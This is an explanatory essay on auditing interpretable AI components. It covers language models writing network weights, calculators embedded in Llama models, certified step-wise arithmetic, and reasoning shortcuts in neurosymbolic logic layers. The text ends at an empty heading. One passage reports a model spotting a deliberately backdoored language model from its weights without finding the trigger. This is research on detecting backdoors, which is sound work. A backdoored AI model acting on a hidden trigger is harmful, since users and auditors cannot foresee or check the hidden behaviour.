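In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that frontier language models can write a network's weights directly, without training or a compiler, which they called weight-space programming. According to their abstract, quoted in Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote small networks that outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps. A model that writes weights can also supply design notes on what each part is for, and an auditor needs to know whether the weights match the notes.

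Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested this for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. According to Astra's notes, the first layer of its network calculates where the ball will land and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero. The researchers gave the weights, the rules and the game's code to two models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network or simulate the game.

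Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models' descriptions of the design also matched the notes: two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. They found no connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. The task did not include the notes, so this agreement is good evidence that the notes are faithful, at least for this network.

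The evidence doesn't extend to design notes in general. Goworek and colleagues also obtained matching programs for weaker networks, including one that scored 1 point, while Astra's scored about 500. A model could write sensible notes for a network like that even though the network's weights carry out the plan badly. An auditor would discover this by decompiling the weights, as the researchers did, but not by reading the notes.

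In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) use another check, having language models write transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication. They told the models to keep the weights understandable. All the networks that Opus 5.5 wrote got every hidden test question right. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 weights.

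The program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from (12, 18), it gets (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three ReLU units are enough for each step, and the network repeats the step 1,000 times. An auditor can read this method and work out where it fails. The pair (999, 1) needs exactly 1,000 steps, but (5000, 1) would still be at (4000, 1) when the network stopped. The program got a perfect score in testing, but the test used only three-digit numbers, so it could not have revealed this limit.

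To check that people could understand the networks, Mehta and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks were fully accurate on all 13 tasks. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the descriptions were faithful, because a network that used a different correct sorting method would also be accurate. The networks' sizes are more informative, since those rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, while those built without one had about 2,000 times as many. The descriptions therefore conveyed something specific about the design. Repeating the test with a different company's model would be useful, because the same model wrote the networks, described them and rebuilt them.

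The method works less well on tasks without a known algorithm. The best network for classifying the sentiment of sentences uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. Each piece is readable, but the networks for language tasks have around 190,000 weights. Across these tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with those of the originals, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. A 200-word summary of such a network evidently leaves out much of what it does.

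Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit with images. The networks Astra wrote by hand to recognise handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. Astra's detectors for strokes and loops worked fairly well for 0s and 1s but recognised only about one in five 9s.

The models were also much worse at explaining trained weights than written ones. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could identify where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In all 10 attempts, it picked out, from the weights alone, a small language model that someone had deliberately corrupted during training. It never found the input that triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour.

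## Calculators inside language models

Designers can place a calculator between two layers of a pretrained language model as ordinary code, rather than compiling it into weights. The arithmetic is exact from the start, and training only has to produce the parts that pass numbers in and results out. Three groups built systems like this in 2024 and 2025, and all three describe them as interpretable.

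### One sum through the Integrated Gated Calculator

Dietz and Klakow inserted their Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC) after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B and left the host model's weights unchanged. They trained only the input and output mappings, which have 17 million weights.

Suppose a user asks, "What is 324 times 87?" The IGC starts calculating only when the message ends, because the problem may be incomplete until then. Dietz and Klakow call the token that marks the end the anchor token. An attention step compares a query computed from the anchor token with every earlier token and gathers information from those that match it best. If training has gone well, these are the tokens for 324, "times" and 87.

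The input mapping then fills a row of digit slots for each number. For every slot it outputs eleven probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9 and one for "no digit here". The slots run from the left, so 87 should come out as 8, 7 and then blanks. This order suits Llama's tokenizer, which cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. When Dietz and Klakow aligned the digits from the right instead, training often failed or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The mapping must also get the blanks right, because a 0 in the third slot of 87 would change the operand to 870 and the product to 281,880.

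Next, the calculator selects the most probable option in each slot and the most probable operation. It computes the sum, difference, product and quotient in parallel and combines them in a weighted average. The chosen operation's result should have a weight of 1 and the other three a weight of 0, so the calculator shouldn't produce the blends that soft interpreters do.

The output mapping turns 28,188 back into activations and uses them to modify the tokens that follow the anchor token. A learned gate sets how strongly the result changes each token, and a gate near zero leaves the token unchanged. The model runs the calculator once, stores the result and reuses it for every token of the answer. About 30 more layers of Llama then convert the modified activations into printed digits.

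### Why the operands need labels

The calculator works on whole digits, so it passes no gradient back to the input mapping. Suppose the mapping misreads the first digit of 87, giving 3 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. The calculator uses 3 and returns 324 × 37 = 11,988. If a small weight change raises the probability of 8 to 0.41, the calculator still uses 3 and returns the same answer. The loss stays the same, so the improvement produces no training signal.

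Dietz and Klakow avoid this problem by labelling each training example with its operands and operation. A second loss, −log p, applies directly to the probability p of the correct digit. Even a small increase in p lowers this loss, for example from 0.92 at p = 0.4 to 0.89 at p = 0.41, so training has a gradient to follow. They also feed the correct result to the output mapping during training, so that mapping can start learning before the input mapping is reliable.

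The labels also help an auditor, because training on them penalises wrong operands that happen to give the right answer, such as 162 and 174 for this question. This protection depends on the quality of the labels. A program can fill them in for simple templates. For word problems, Dietz and Klakow suggest having the language model annotate its own training text with calculations, and keeping the annotations whose results make the text easier to predict. A wrong calculation with the right result could pass that filter. For example, if a story about two boxes of six eggs ends with 12 eggs, "3 × 4" predicts the ending as well as "2 × 6".

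### Results with and without a shortcut

Dietz and Klakow tested the IGC on BigBench Arithmetic, a benchmark of the four basic operations with numbers of up to five digits. They compared it with the same Llama model fine-tuned on the same data using an ordinary adapter that added as many weights.

| | Fine-tuned Llama | Llama with IGC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Subtraction | 0.88 | 0.99 |
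| Multiplication | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Division | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Training took two to four days on one GPU with 10,000 examples, and repeated runs gave similar results. The questions followed simple templates and each contained only one calculation, so the scores don't measure how well the input mapping would find the operands in longer text.

Dietz and Klakow also built a version with a trainable shortcut, in which the input mapping sends an extra output straight to the output mapping, bypassing the calculator. Gradients can flow through this path, so the whole module can learn from final answers. A module with only the shortcut did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. With both the shortcut and the calculator, accuracy varied widely between runs and ended lower than with the calculator alone. Dietz and Klakow suspect that the shortcut learns faster than the calculator's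 mappings but generalises badly, and then interferes with them.

For an auditor, the shortcut would be a deliberate bypass, and leaving it out also improved accuracy in this case. Other routes remain, though, because Llama's own layers still process the question.

### Choosing the operation from activations and the numbers from the text

*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations of Llama 3 8B only to choose the operation. A string parser, which is an ordinary program, supplies the numbers by picking the most recent ones out of the text.

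The calculator is a small symbolic network called OccamNet. Its units are ten functions, including the four basic operations, square root, logarithm and sine. Its weights assign a probability to each way of connecting the inputs to a function. At every token, a learned decoder uses Llama's activations to set these weights. The system then samples 100 functions from OccamNet and uses the most probable one. A second decoder, the switch, outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the system prints OccamNet's result, and otherwise it prints Llama's next token. If a story starts with 6 and 7 apples, the system might print 13, continue with Llama's tokens until someone eats two apples, and then compute 13 − 2 = 11.

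This design needs no labels for the operation. During training, the system samples 1,000 functions per token, checks which ones give the correct answer, and raises their probability. The gradient passes through these probabilities, not through the arithmetic. A wrong function can occasionally be rewarded, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4, but this is rare when the numbers come from a wide range. Training on answers is also safer here than for the IGC, because the parser supplies the numbers and the decoder can't learn to alter them. The switch does need labels, and Dugan and colleagues wrote many of its training examples by hand.

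The system correctly answered all 9,000 single-operation test problems, including multiplications of seven-digit numbers, on which Llama without OccamNet scored zero. On word problems with awkward decimals, accuracy rose from 57.3% for plain Llama to 96.0%, but on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%. Dugan and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the switch. Llama often writes phrases like "5% of this gives", which take two operations, and the switch then activates OccamNet, which can only do one. For 5% of 240, a log might show "5 × 240 = 1,200" when the answer is 12. These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published later that year, Dugan and colleagues report better average results than GPT-4o across a range of mathematical benchmarks, so they may have fixed some of these failures.

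Llama also sometimes added extra digits after OccamNet's result, much as Granite did after the output of Sah's compiled circuits. Dugan and colleagues stopped this by putting a line break after every result.

### Numbers packed into one vector

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), at the University of Waterloo, extract operands from a model in a third way. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, they convert the model's activations into a vector with a known structure, from which a program can look up each digit.

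The structure depends on an operation called binding, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. For example, binding (5, 1, 2) with (0, 1, 0) moves every number one place to the right and gives (2, 5, 1). Binding the result with (0, 0, 1) moves the numbers two more places and restores (5, 1, 2). Dhanraj and Eliasmith use much longer vectors with more complicated patterns, but they likewise store a value by binding it with a label, and approximately retrieve it by binding the result with the label's inverse.

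With ⊛ for binding, the question "What is 324 times 87 mod 1000?" becomes

x = n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 3 + tens ⊛ 2 + ones ⊛ 4) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 0 + tens ⊛ 8 + ones ⊛ 7) + type ⊛ multiplication

Every word and digit here stands for a fixed vector. To find the tens digit of the second number, a program unbinds x with n₂ and then with "tens", and compares the result with the vectors for the ten digits. The closest match should be 8. The other parts of x add noise, but in a space with thousands of dimensions this noise rarely resembles a digit vector.

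A learned linear encoder produces x from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 17. The program looks up the type of problem and proceeds only if the match score exceeds 0.8. In one example, a question about remainders matched the right type with a score of 1.03. A question about integer division, which the encoder had not seen in training, scored only 0.57, so Llama answered it alone. When there is a match, an ordinary Python function computes the answer, which was 188 for the remainder question. A learned decoder converts the answer into activations, and the system averages these with Llama's original activations at that layer, giving both equal weight.

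*Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025), a master's thesis on the same system, reports that accuracy rose from 1.1% to 95.6% on three-digit multiplication (keeping the last three digits of the answer), but only from 7.0% to 58.9% on finding the remainder of a squared number.

Researchers can also use this kind of encoding just to read a model. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) trains a small network to turn activations into structured vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, and gets 94% of the signs right on average. This is accurate enough for look-ups because a vector with 6% of its signs flipped still has a similarity of 0.88 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a probe doesn't affect the model's answers, so it can log the operands of a sum but can't correct the result.

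### How far the interpretability claims hold up

The claims rest on people being able to read some of the values inside these systems. Dietz and Klakow point to the explicit operands and operator and to the gates. IAIFI, an AI and physics institute that supported the work of Dugan and colleagues, promises "complete transparency into how every answer was reached" in a summary and says that users can see which operation the system selected "and why". Users can see the operation, but the reason for the choice lies in Llama's activations and a learned decoder, which nobody has explained.

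An auditor first has to check that the module computes correctly, which is easy in all three systems because the calculator is ordinary code. It is harder to check that the module's inputs match their labels. Dietz and Klakow did not report how often the IGC's operands were correct, but wrong operands seldom give the right product, so a multiplication accuracy of 99% suggests that the operands were nearly always right on those templates. OccamLLM's parser takes the most recent numbers in the text as operands, which guarantees that they appear there but not that they are the relevant ones.

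Dhanraj directly measured how often the encoder misread the operands' digits. It misread the ones digit in 0.49% of cases, the tens digit in 1.2% and the hundreds digit in 0.57%. The earlier paper with Eliasmith gives slightly higher rates, between 1% and 2%. If the errors in the thesis were independent of each other, the encoder would read all six digits of a question correctly about 96% of the time. It always identified the type of problem correctly for types it had seen in training.

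*Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a self-published 2026 draft by Videla, went further in checking where operands come from. Its system reads the operation and two numbers of up to four digits from layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B and passes them to Python. No part of the system is allowed to use the text of the question. Videla replayed 15,558 stored runs using only the permitted data, and all of them reproduced. The share of exact answers ranged from 86.5% for multiplication to 96.9% for least common multiples. The system also stayed inactive on 10,200 texts that contained numbers or quoted sums but did not ask for a calculation. Videla wrote those texts within the same project and recommends testing on an independent set next.

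Videla argues that the choice of layer matters because reading numbers from their own tokens in an early layer would be too close to parsing the text. The IGC sits after layer 1, so by that standard it probably shows little about how Llama itself represents a calculation. This matters to an auditor who takes the operands as evidence of what Llama was working out, but not to one who only wants to know whether the calculator received the 324 in the question.

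The evidence is weaker on whether the module's result determines the answer. In OccamLLM, the result determines the answer whenever the switch is above 0.5, because the system prints the result directly. In the IGC, a gate shows how strongly the result changes a token's activations near the start of the network, but later layers could ignore or amplify that change. Dietz and Klakow say that the gates make the effect measurable, but they don't report any gate values or any test in which they overwrote the result.

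Dhanraj's thesis shows why such a test is needed. In a later version, a small transformer replaced the linear encoder and read the activations at layer 2. On remainder questions, it read over 99% of the digits correctly, but only 87.0% of the final answers were right. Dhanraj suggests that changing one token's activations at a single layer may not be enough to steer Llama on these problems. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 46 remainder questions, so the gap may amount to only a few answers. Still, a log of the operands would have looked nearly perfect despite the wrong answers.

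Videla had the same difficulty writing corrected answers into Llama's activations. The tested writes were no more accurate than correcting the printed token, and they disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. Reading an operand from a model therefore seems much easier than getting the model to use a result.

None of these systems prevents the language model from reaching an answer without the calculator. The Waterloo system keeps half of Llama's original activations, so the later layers can still work from the question. For the IGC, the fine-tuned baseline gives a rough idea of what Llama could do without the calculator. It got 22% of multiplications right, so most of the IGC's correct products must depend on the calculator. But it got 95% of additions right, so the IGC's 99% on addition is almost no evidence that the model used the calculator's result. In OccamLLM, the switch value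 at least shows whether each number came from OccamNet or from Llama.

### What an external calculator call leaves behind

Most language models that use a calculator call one outside the network. The model writes a request such as "324 * 87" as text, another program computes the result, and the result goes back into the text for the model to read. Anyone with the full transcript can check the operands against the question, even if the designers didn't plan for audits. Dietz and Klakow acknowledge this in a table comparing their system with the alternatives, where they list tool use as having explicit representations. Dugan and colleagues describe it as interpretable in a similar table.

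Moving the calculator inside the network removes that record. The IGC produces no tokens for its operands, which exist only as values in the computer's memory while it answers. Internal calculators are fast because they skip such tokens, many of which an auditor would have read. GPT-4o with a code interpreter used an average of over 54 tokens per arithmetic problem, while OccamLLM printed the result in its first step.

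Designers can restore the record by logging the operands, the operation, the result and any gate or switch values each time the module runs. This should add little overhead, since each calculation involves only a few of these numbers. An IGC log should also include the digit probabilities, because the chosen digit alone doesn't show whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. But someone has to decide to keep the log, and users would depend on the operator to show it to them.

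A model that calls an external tool can misquote or ignore the reply, so a request in the transcript doesn't prove that the result determined the answer. A code interpreter can run any program the model writes, and a long program takes more work to check than one operation on two numbers. OccamNet can apply only its ten functions, which limits both what an auditor has to consider and the harm a bad request could do.

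The two approaches can be combined, as in Qwenputer, where the processor is inside the network but the requests appear in the text. For an auditor, whether the request is written down probably matters more than where the calculation runs.

### What Sketchpad's certificate covers

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides a guarantee for arithmetic that a network has learned, without a hand-written calculator. It trains Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images, to do written arithmetic one step at a time. The fixed part is a conventional program, the runtime, which lays out the digits on a sheet, shows the model three cells at a time and writes down its output.

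To add 47 and 38, the runtime first shows the model an empty carry cell, a 7 and an 8. The model outputs 15, and the runtime writes the 5 and carries the 1. It then shows 1, 4 and 3, and the model outputs 8. The model receives only these three cells at each step, so its output can't depend on how many digits the numbers have. A carry cell is blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or one of ten digits, so addition has only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. With multiplication, subtraction and the steps for division, the total is 2,446.

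Mohsenvand checked every view on the list, and the model was right every time. This guarantees that the whole calculation is correct, because after each correct step the sheet looks as it should, so the next view is also on the list. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second proof shows that the guarantee depends on each step reading only three cells. If each step could also read earlier steps, as in ordinary written-out reasoning, then for any finite set of tests some model would pass them all and still fail on a longer problem.

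The certificate also allows for rounding. On the laptop that ran the model, the correct output always led the next best by at least 3.02 points, so changing the scores by less than 1.51 points cannot alter an answer. Processing several views together stayed within that limit in tests, shifting scores by at most 1.09 points. Compression to 4 bits can shift them much more. In an earlier version, it turned a 9.4-point lead into an 8.9-point deficit. The guarantee therefore applies only to one set of model files on one kind of hardware. A full check takes 3.5 minutes, but by default the software repeats only the 10% of checks with the smallest leads on a new device.

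In a comparison on 220 sums and products, Sketchpad got every answer right. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three made no mistakes on products of up to 20 digits, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Large models that can reason at length therefore need a built-in calculator for accuracy much less than Llama 3 did. But GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums looked just like its correct ones, and the certificate is meant to exclude such errors.

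The certificate covers only the model's output on each view. It doesn't show how the network produces that output, though an auditor who has checked every case may not need to know. It also depends on the runtime presenting the right views and on the written methods of arithmetic being correct. Mohsenvand tested the runtime, which checks each view as it runs, but the Lean proofs don't cover its code.

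The certificate also doesn't cover turning a question into a calculation. When a version of the model trained for conversation needs an exact result, it writes a short program for the sheet. In tests on new phrasings, it wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems, which the sheet would then carry out without error. The program appears in the reply, so a reader can compare it with the question.

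## Logic layers and whether their symbols mean what they are called

A calculator usually gets its operands from the text of a question, where a person can read them, but a logic layer works on concepts such as "red light present", which a network must first recognise in an image. People write the layer's rules, so it is a fixed module, and the network that predicts the concepts is its input mapping. Designers seldom have labels for the concepts, because someone would have to mark them in every image. They usually train the network only on final answers, such as whether a car should stop, and rely on the rules to give each concept its intended meaning. The rules often fail to do this, even when the answers are right.

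### From concepts to an answer

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is probably the best-known system of this kind. It computes the probability of an answer y for an input x as

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c; K) p(c | x)

Here K stands for the rules and c for one complete set of concept values, and the sum runs over all such sets. The network supplies p(c | x), the probability that the image shows exactly those concepts. The rules supply p(y | c; K), which is 1 if y follows from c and 0 if y contradicts it. (If the rules allow several answers, each gets an equal share.)

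Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the car must stop for either. DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent once the image is known, so it multiplies their probabilities. It gets 0.18 for both being present, 0.72 for only a red light, 0.02 for only a pedestrian and 0.08 for neither. The car must stop in the first three cases, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

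This sum changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, so DeepProbLog, unlike Dietz and Klakow's calculator, can learn from final answers alone. It also applies the rules to each definite set of concepts separately, so it never runs a rule on a blend. The drawback is the number of sets, which is about 2.1 million for 21 yes-or-no concepts. To handle this, DeepProbLog converts the rules into a circuit that reuses repeated parts of the sum.

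The Semantic Loss uses the same sum only as a training penalty:

penalty = −log Σ p(c | x), summed over the sets c that fit the correct answer

In the example, the penalty is −log 0.92 = 0.08 if the correct answer is "stop" and −log 0.08 = 2.5 if it is "go". After training, the network produces answers without using the rules.

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In a common version, "and" multiplies two degrees, so if "red light" has a degree of 0.9, "red light and red light" has a degree of 0.81. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore train the network differently. To answer a question, the system takes the most likely concepts and picks the answer that best satisfies the rules.

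In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues compare what these designs guarantee. DeepProbLog gives every answer that breaks the rules a probability of exactly zero. The Semantic Loss offers this guarantee only if the penalty reaches exactly zero in training, and even then the network may break the rules on new images. Logic Tensor Networks do use the rules when answering, but their output can be inconsistent if the most likely concepts contradict each other, for example "road clear" and "obstacle".

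Even DeepProbLog's guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer. It ensures that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" concept is on, but the concept may be off when a pedestrian is in the road. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) proves that DeepProbLog fits its training answers as well as possible exactly when every set of concepts to which it gives nonzero probability leads to the right answer. Those concepts don't have to match what the image shows. The paper also points out that DeepProbLog's logic layer has the same effect on the network as the Semantic Loss. Running the rules every time therefore makes the answers consistent, but there is no reason to expect it to give the concepts better meanings.

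### Sixty ways to read four digits

In a standard test for these systems, a network receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule is addition. Suppose the training set contains only two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The same network processes each image separately.

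The network could learn to read every digit correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would then compute 4 + 5 as 3 + 6 = 9 and 3 + 2 as 1 + 4 = 5. Both answers would be right, and the logic layer would have added correctly. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding that still gives correct answers under the given rules.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six add up to 5. The two examples have no digit in common, so any reading of the first can be combined with any reading of the second. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 mappings that fit the training data perfectly and have the same training loss, but only one of them is intended.

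In Madsen and Johansen's experiment with multiplied digits, an unusual weight of 0.1 revealed that the network was reading 9 as 81. A fixed rule has no weights that could reveal a misreading. A log of this system would show "3 + 6 = 9", and someone would have to look at the images to notice the misreading.

Well-chosen examples can remove the ambiguity. If the training set also contains two images of a 5 with the answer 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. Six mappings remain, because 3 and 2 are still free. Another example, with images of a 5 and a 3 and the answer 8, fixes both and leaves only the intended mapping.

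*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a test called MNIST-Half, which starts with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network can only output digits from 0 to 4, these sums allow three readings of the images of 2, 3 and 4: as 2, 3, 4, as 3, 2, 3, or as 4, 1, 2. The paper then adds 0 + 2 = 2, followed by similar sums for 3 and 4. The hypothesis is that the network will read digits better as the rules get tighter. In theory, adding 0 + 2 = 2 is enough to rule out the wrong readings, because once 2 is fixed, the original sums determine 3 and 4.

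### A false reason for stopping

In the driving example, the car must stop for either a pedestrian or a red light. A network can therefore switch on "red light" whenever it sees either one and still give the right answer every time. If a pedestrian steps into the road at a green light, the car stops and the explanation given is that the light is red. This explanation correctly identifies the concept that triggered the rule but is wrong about the light.

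Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help, because the right and wrong groundings give the same answer on every possible image. The error matters once someone reuses the concepts. Marra and colleagues give the example of an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. With the faulty concepts, it would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would have the same problem, because it would apply to the network's "pedestrian" concept.

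A shortcut does no harm on familiar kinds of input if the system will only ever apply the rules it was trained with and nobody needs its explanations, but an auditor does need them.

### When the rules determine the meaning

Because the rules are explicit, researchers can work out which wrong groundings a task allows without looking inside a network. Let g be the true concepts in an image and β(g) the answer that the rules give for them. A mapping α says which concepts the network reports when the true ones are g. It fits the training data if

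β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that pass this test, minus one for the correct mapping. In a driving task with just the two concepts, three of the four combinations mean "stop", and the network can report any of the three in place of any other. The fourth combination, with neither concept, can only be reported correctly. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of them shortcuts. In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of passing mappings by M to the power M, which grows very quickly with M.

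These are only the mappings that always assign the same concepts to the same combination. A network can also mix them, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" half the probability each. For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, researchers have proved that if the count is zero, there are no such mixtures either, and any network that fits the answers perfectly has the intended concepts. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that there is unlimited training data. For Logic Tensor Networks, the result depends on which versions of "and" and "or" they use.

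The full digit-sum task meets the condition if the network reads each image separately. When the training set contains every pair, 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the reading of 0, 1 + 1 = 2 fixes the reading of 1, and so on up to 9. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that a property of this kind is what matters for networks that read each item separately: repeating one value must give a different answer from repeating any other. The task of telling whether two bits differ lacks this property, since 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. A network can therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

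Their result also shows that the answers constrain the concepts only loosely. For a task with two items, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the answer error, so an answer error of 1% guarantees only that the concept error is at most on the order of 10%.

If the network processes both images together, shortcuts return even with complete data, because it can output the two digits in the wrong order. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained networks on every combination of digits until they had 30 nearly perfect ones for each design. A shortcut had been learned by 97% of the DeepProbLog networks, 83% of those with the Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. None of the networks that had to process each digit separately learned one.

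### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of renaming the concepts that leave every rule true. In their example, a network has to name images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and give each digit a different name. One rule says that the names for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and the other says the same about 1 and 2. Eight namings satisfy both rules. Both rules still hold if the names of 1 and 2 are swapped, and the names within each pair can be swapped independently because no rule connects the two pairs.

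Telling the network that the image of a 1 is a 1 leaves only two of the eight, because this also fixes 2 but still allows 0 and 3 to be swapped. Takemura and colleagues give four, which is correct only if images of different digits may share a name.

They also prove that passing a simple swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a task to be free of shortcuts. A task fails the test if exchanging two names turns one valid naming into another. Suppose the rules say that the second of three images shows one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, where 0 comes after 2. The intended naming is 0, 1, 2. Exchanging any two names breaks a rule, so the task passes, but moving every name up by one gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies both rules.

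Deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every large set. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver that checks a given set and returns any alternative namings. A second procedure then adds rules until only the intended naming remains, which takes at most one step per alternative. Asking a person for labels also rules out alternatives. In favourable cases each label halves the number of candidates, so three labels could settle a choice among eight.

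For larger tasks, a tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts. An auditor could use either tool before anyone trains the network, which seems to be one of the clearest advantages of explicit rules. But the auditor has to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, and that is hard to find out if nobody has labelled the concepts. The tools also show only which shortcuts are possible. To find out whether a particular network has learned one, the auditor needs images with concept labels.

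### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues had such labels and scored the answers separately from the concepts. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, with answers before the slash and concepts after it. All the networks process each digit separately.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 16 digit pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
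| Sums of 3 digit pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products of the same 3 pairs | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products together | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

In the first task, each pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones, which let the network swap even and odd digits. For example, it could read 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 as 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 5 + 5 and 5 + 7 without changing any sums. The concept scores are far below the 10 or so that random guessing would get, so the networks must have recognised the digits fairly consistently but given them the wrong labels.

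A model can also score well on average and still fail completely on one concept. In the product task, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks both scored above 75 on concepts but misidentified one of the digits every time.

The same researchers tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, it reported the same set of concepts whatever the image showed. These concepts are hard to recognise, and even a network trained directly on their labels scored only 60.3 on them. Shortcuts therefore explain only part of the shortfall, probably the roughly 20 points between the two concept scores.

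### Concept labels and extra tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and penalise the network for getting them wrong. On BDD-OIA, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. It did not help with left turns, where many of the labels were wrong.

On the 16 digit pairs, concept labels alone left concept scores near zero for DeepProbLog (0.1) and Logic Tensor Networks (0.2), and raised the score for the Semantic Loss only to 21.5. When Marconato and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often, the scores rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the Semantic Loss. Which combination works seems to depend on the design as well as the task.

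In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Designers can save effort by labelling a few typical examples of each concept and making the network classify new images by their similarity to these. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same concept form clear clusters. Large pretrained models can also reduce the work by supplying labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that these models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

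A second task that uses the same concepts can replace many labels. If the network must give both the sum and the product of two digits, the examples become 4 and 5 with the answers 9 and 20, and 3 and 2 with the answers 5 and 6. Four of the original 60 mappings fit these examples, contrary to the overview's claim that only the intended one does, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum or product. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives 9 and 20. A third task, asking whether the first digit is larger than the second, would exclude the three unintended mappings.

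The last row of the table shows that the method can work very well in practice, but it requires collecting answers for the extra tasks and finding tasks that separate the right concepts. For example, asking for the sum and the position of the larger digit, but not the product, still leaves 15 mappings.

Designers can sometimes change the rules instead. In the driving example, they could add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. The network could then no longer report a red light for every pedestrian, if the training images include pedestrians at green lights. This isn't an option for addition, since changing the rule would change the task.

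Background knowledge about how concepts relate can also help. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds this knowledge during training as a preference rather than a strict rule, and reports gains only where it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave.

### Remedies without labels

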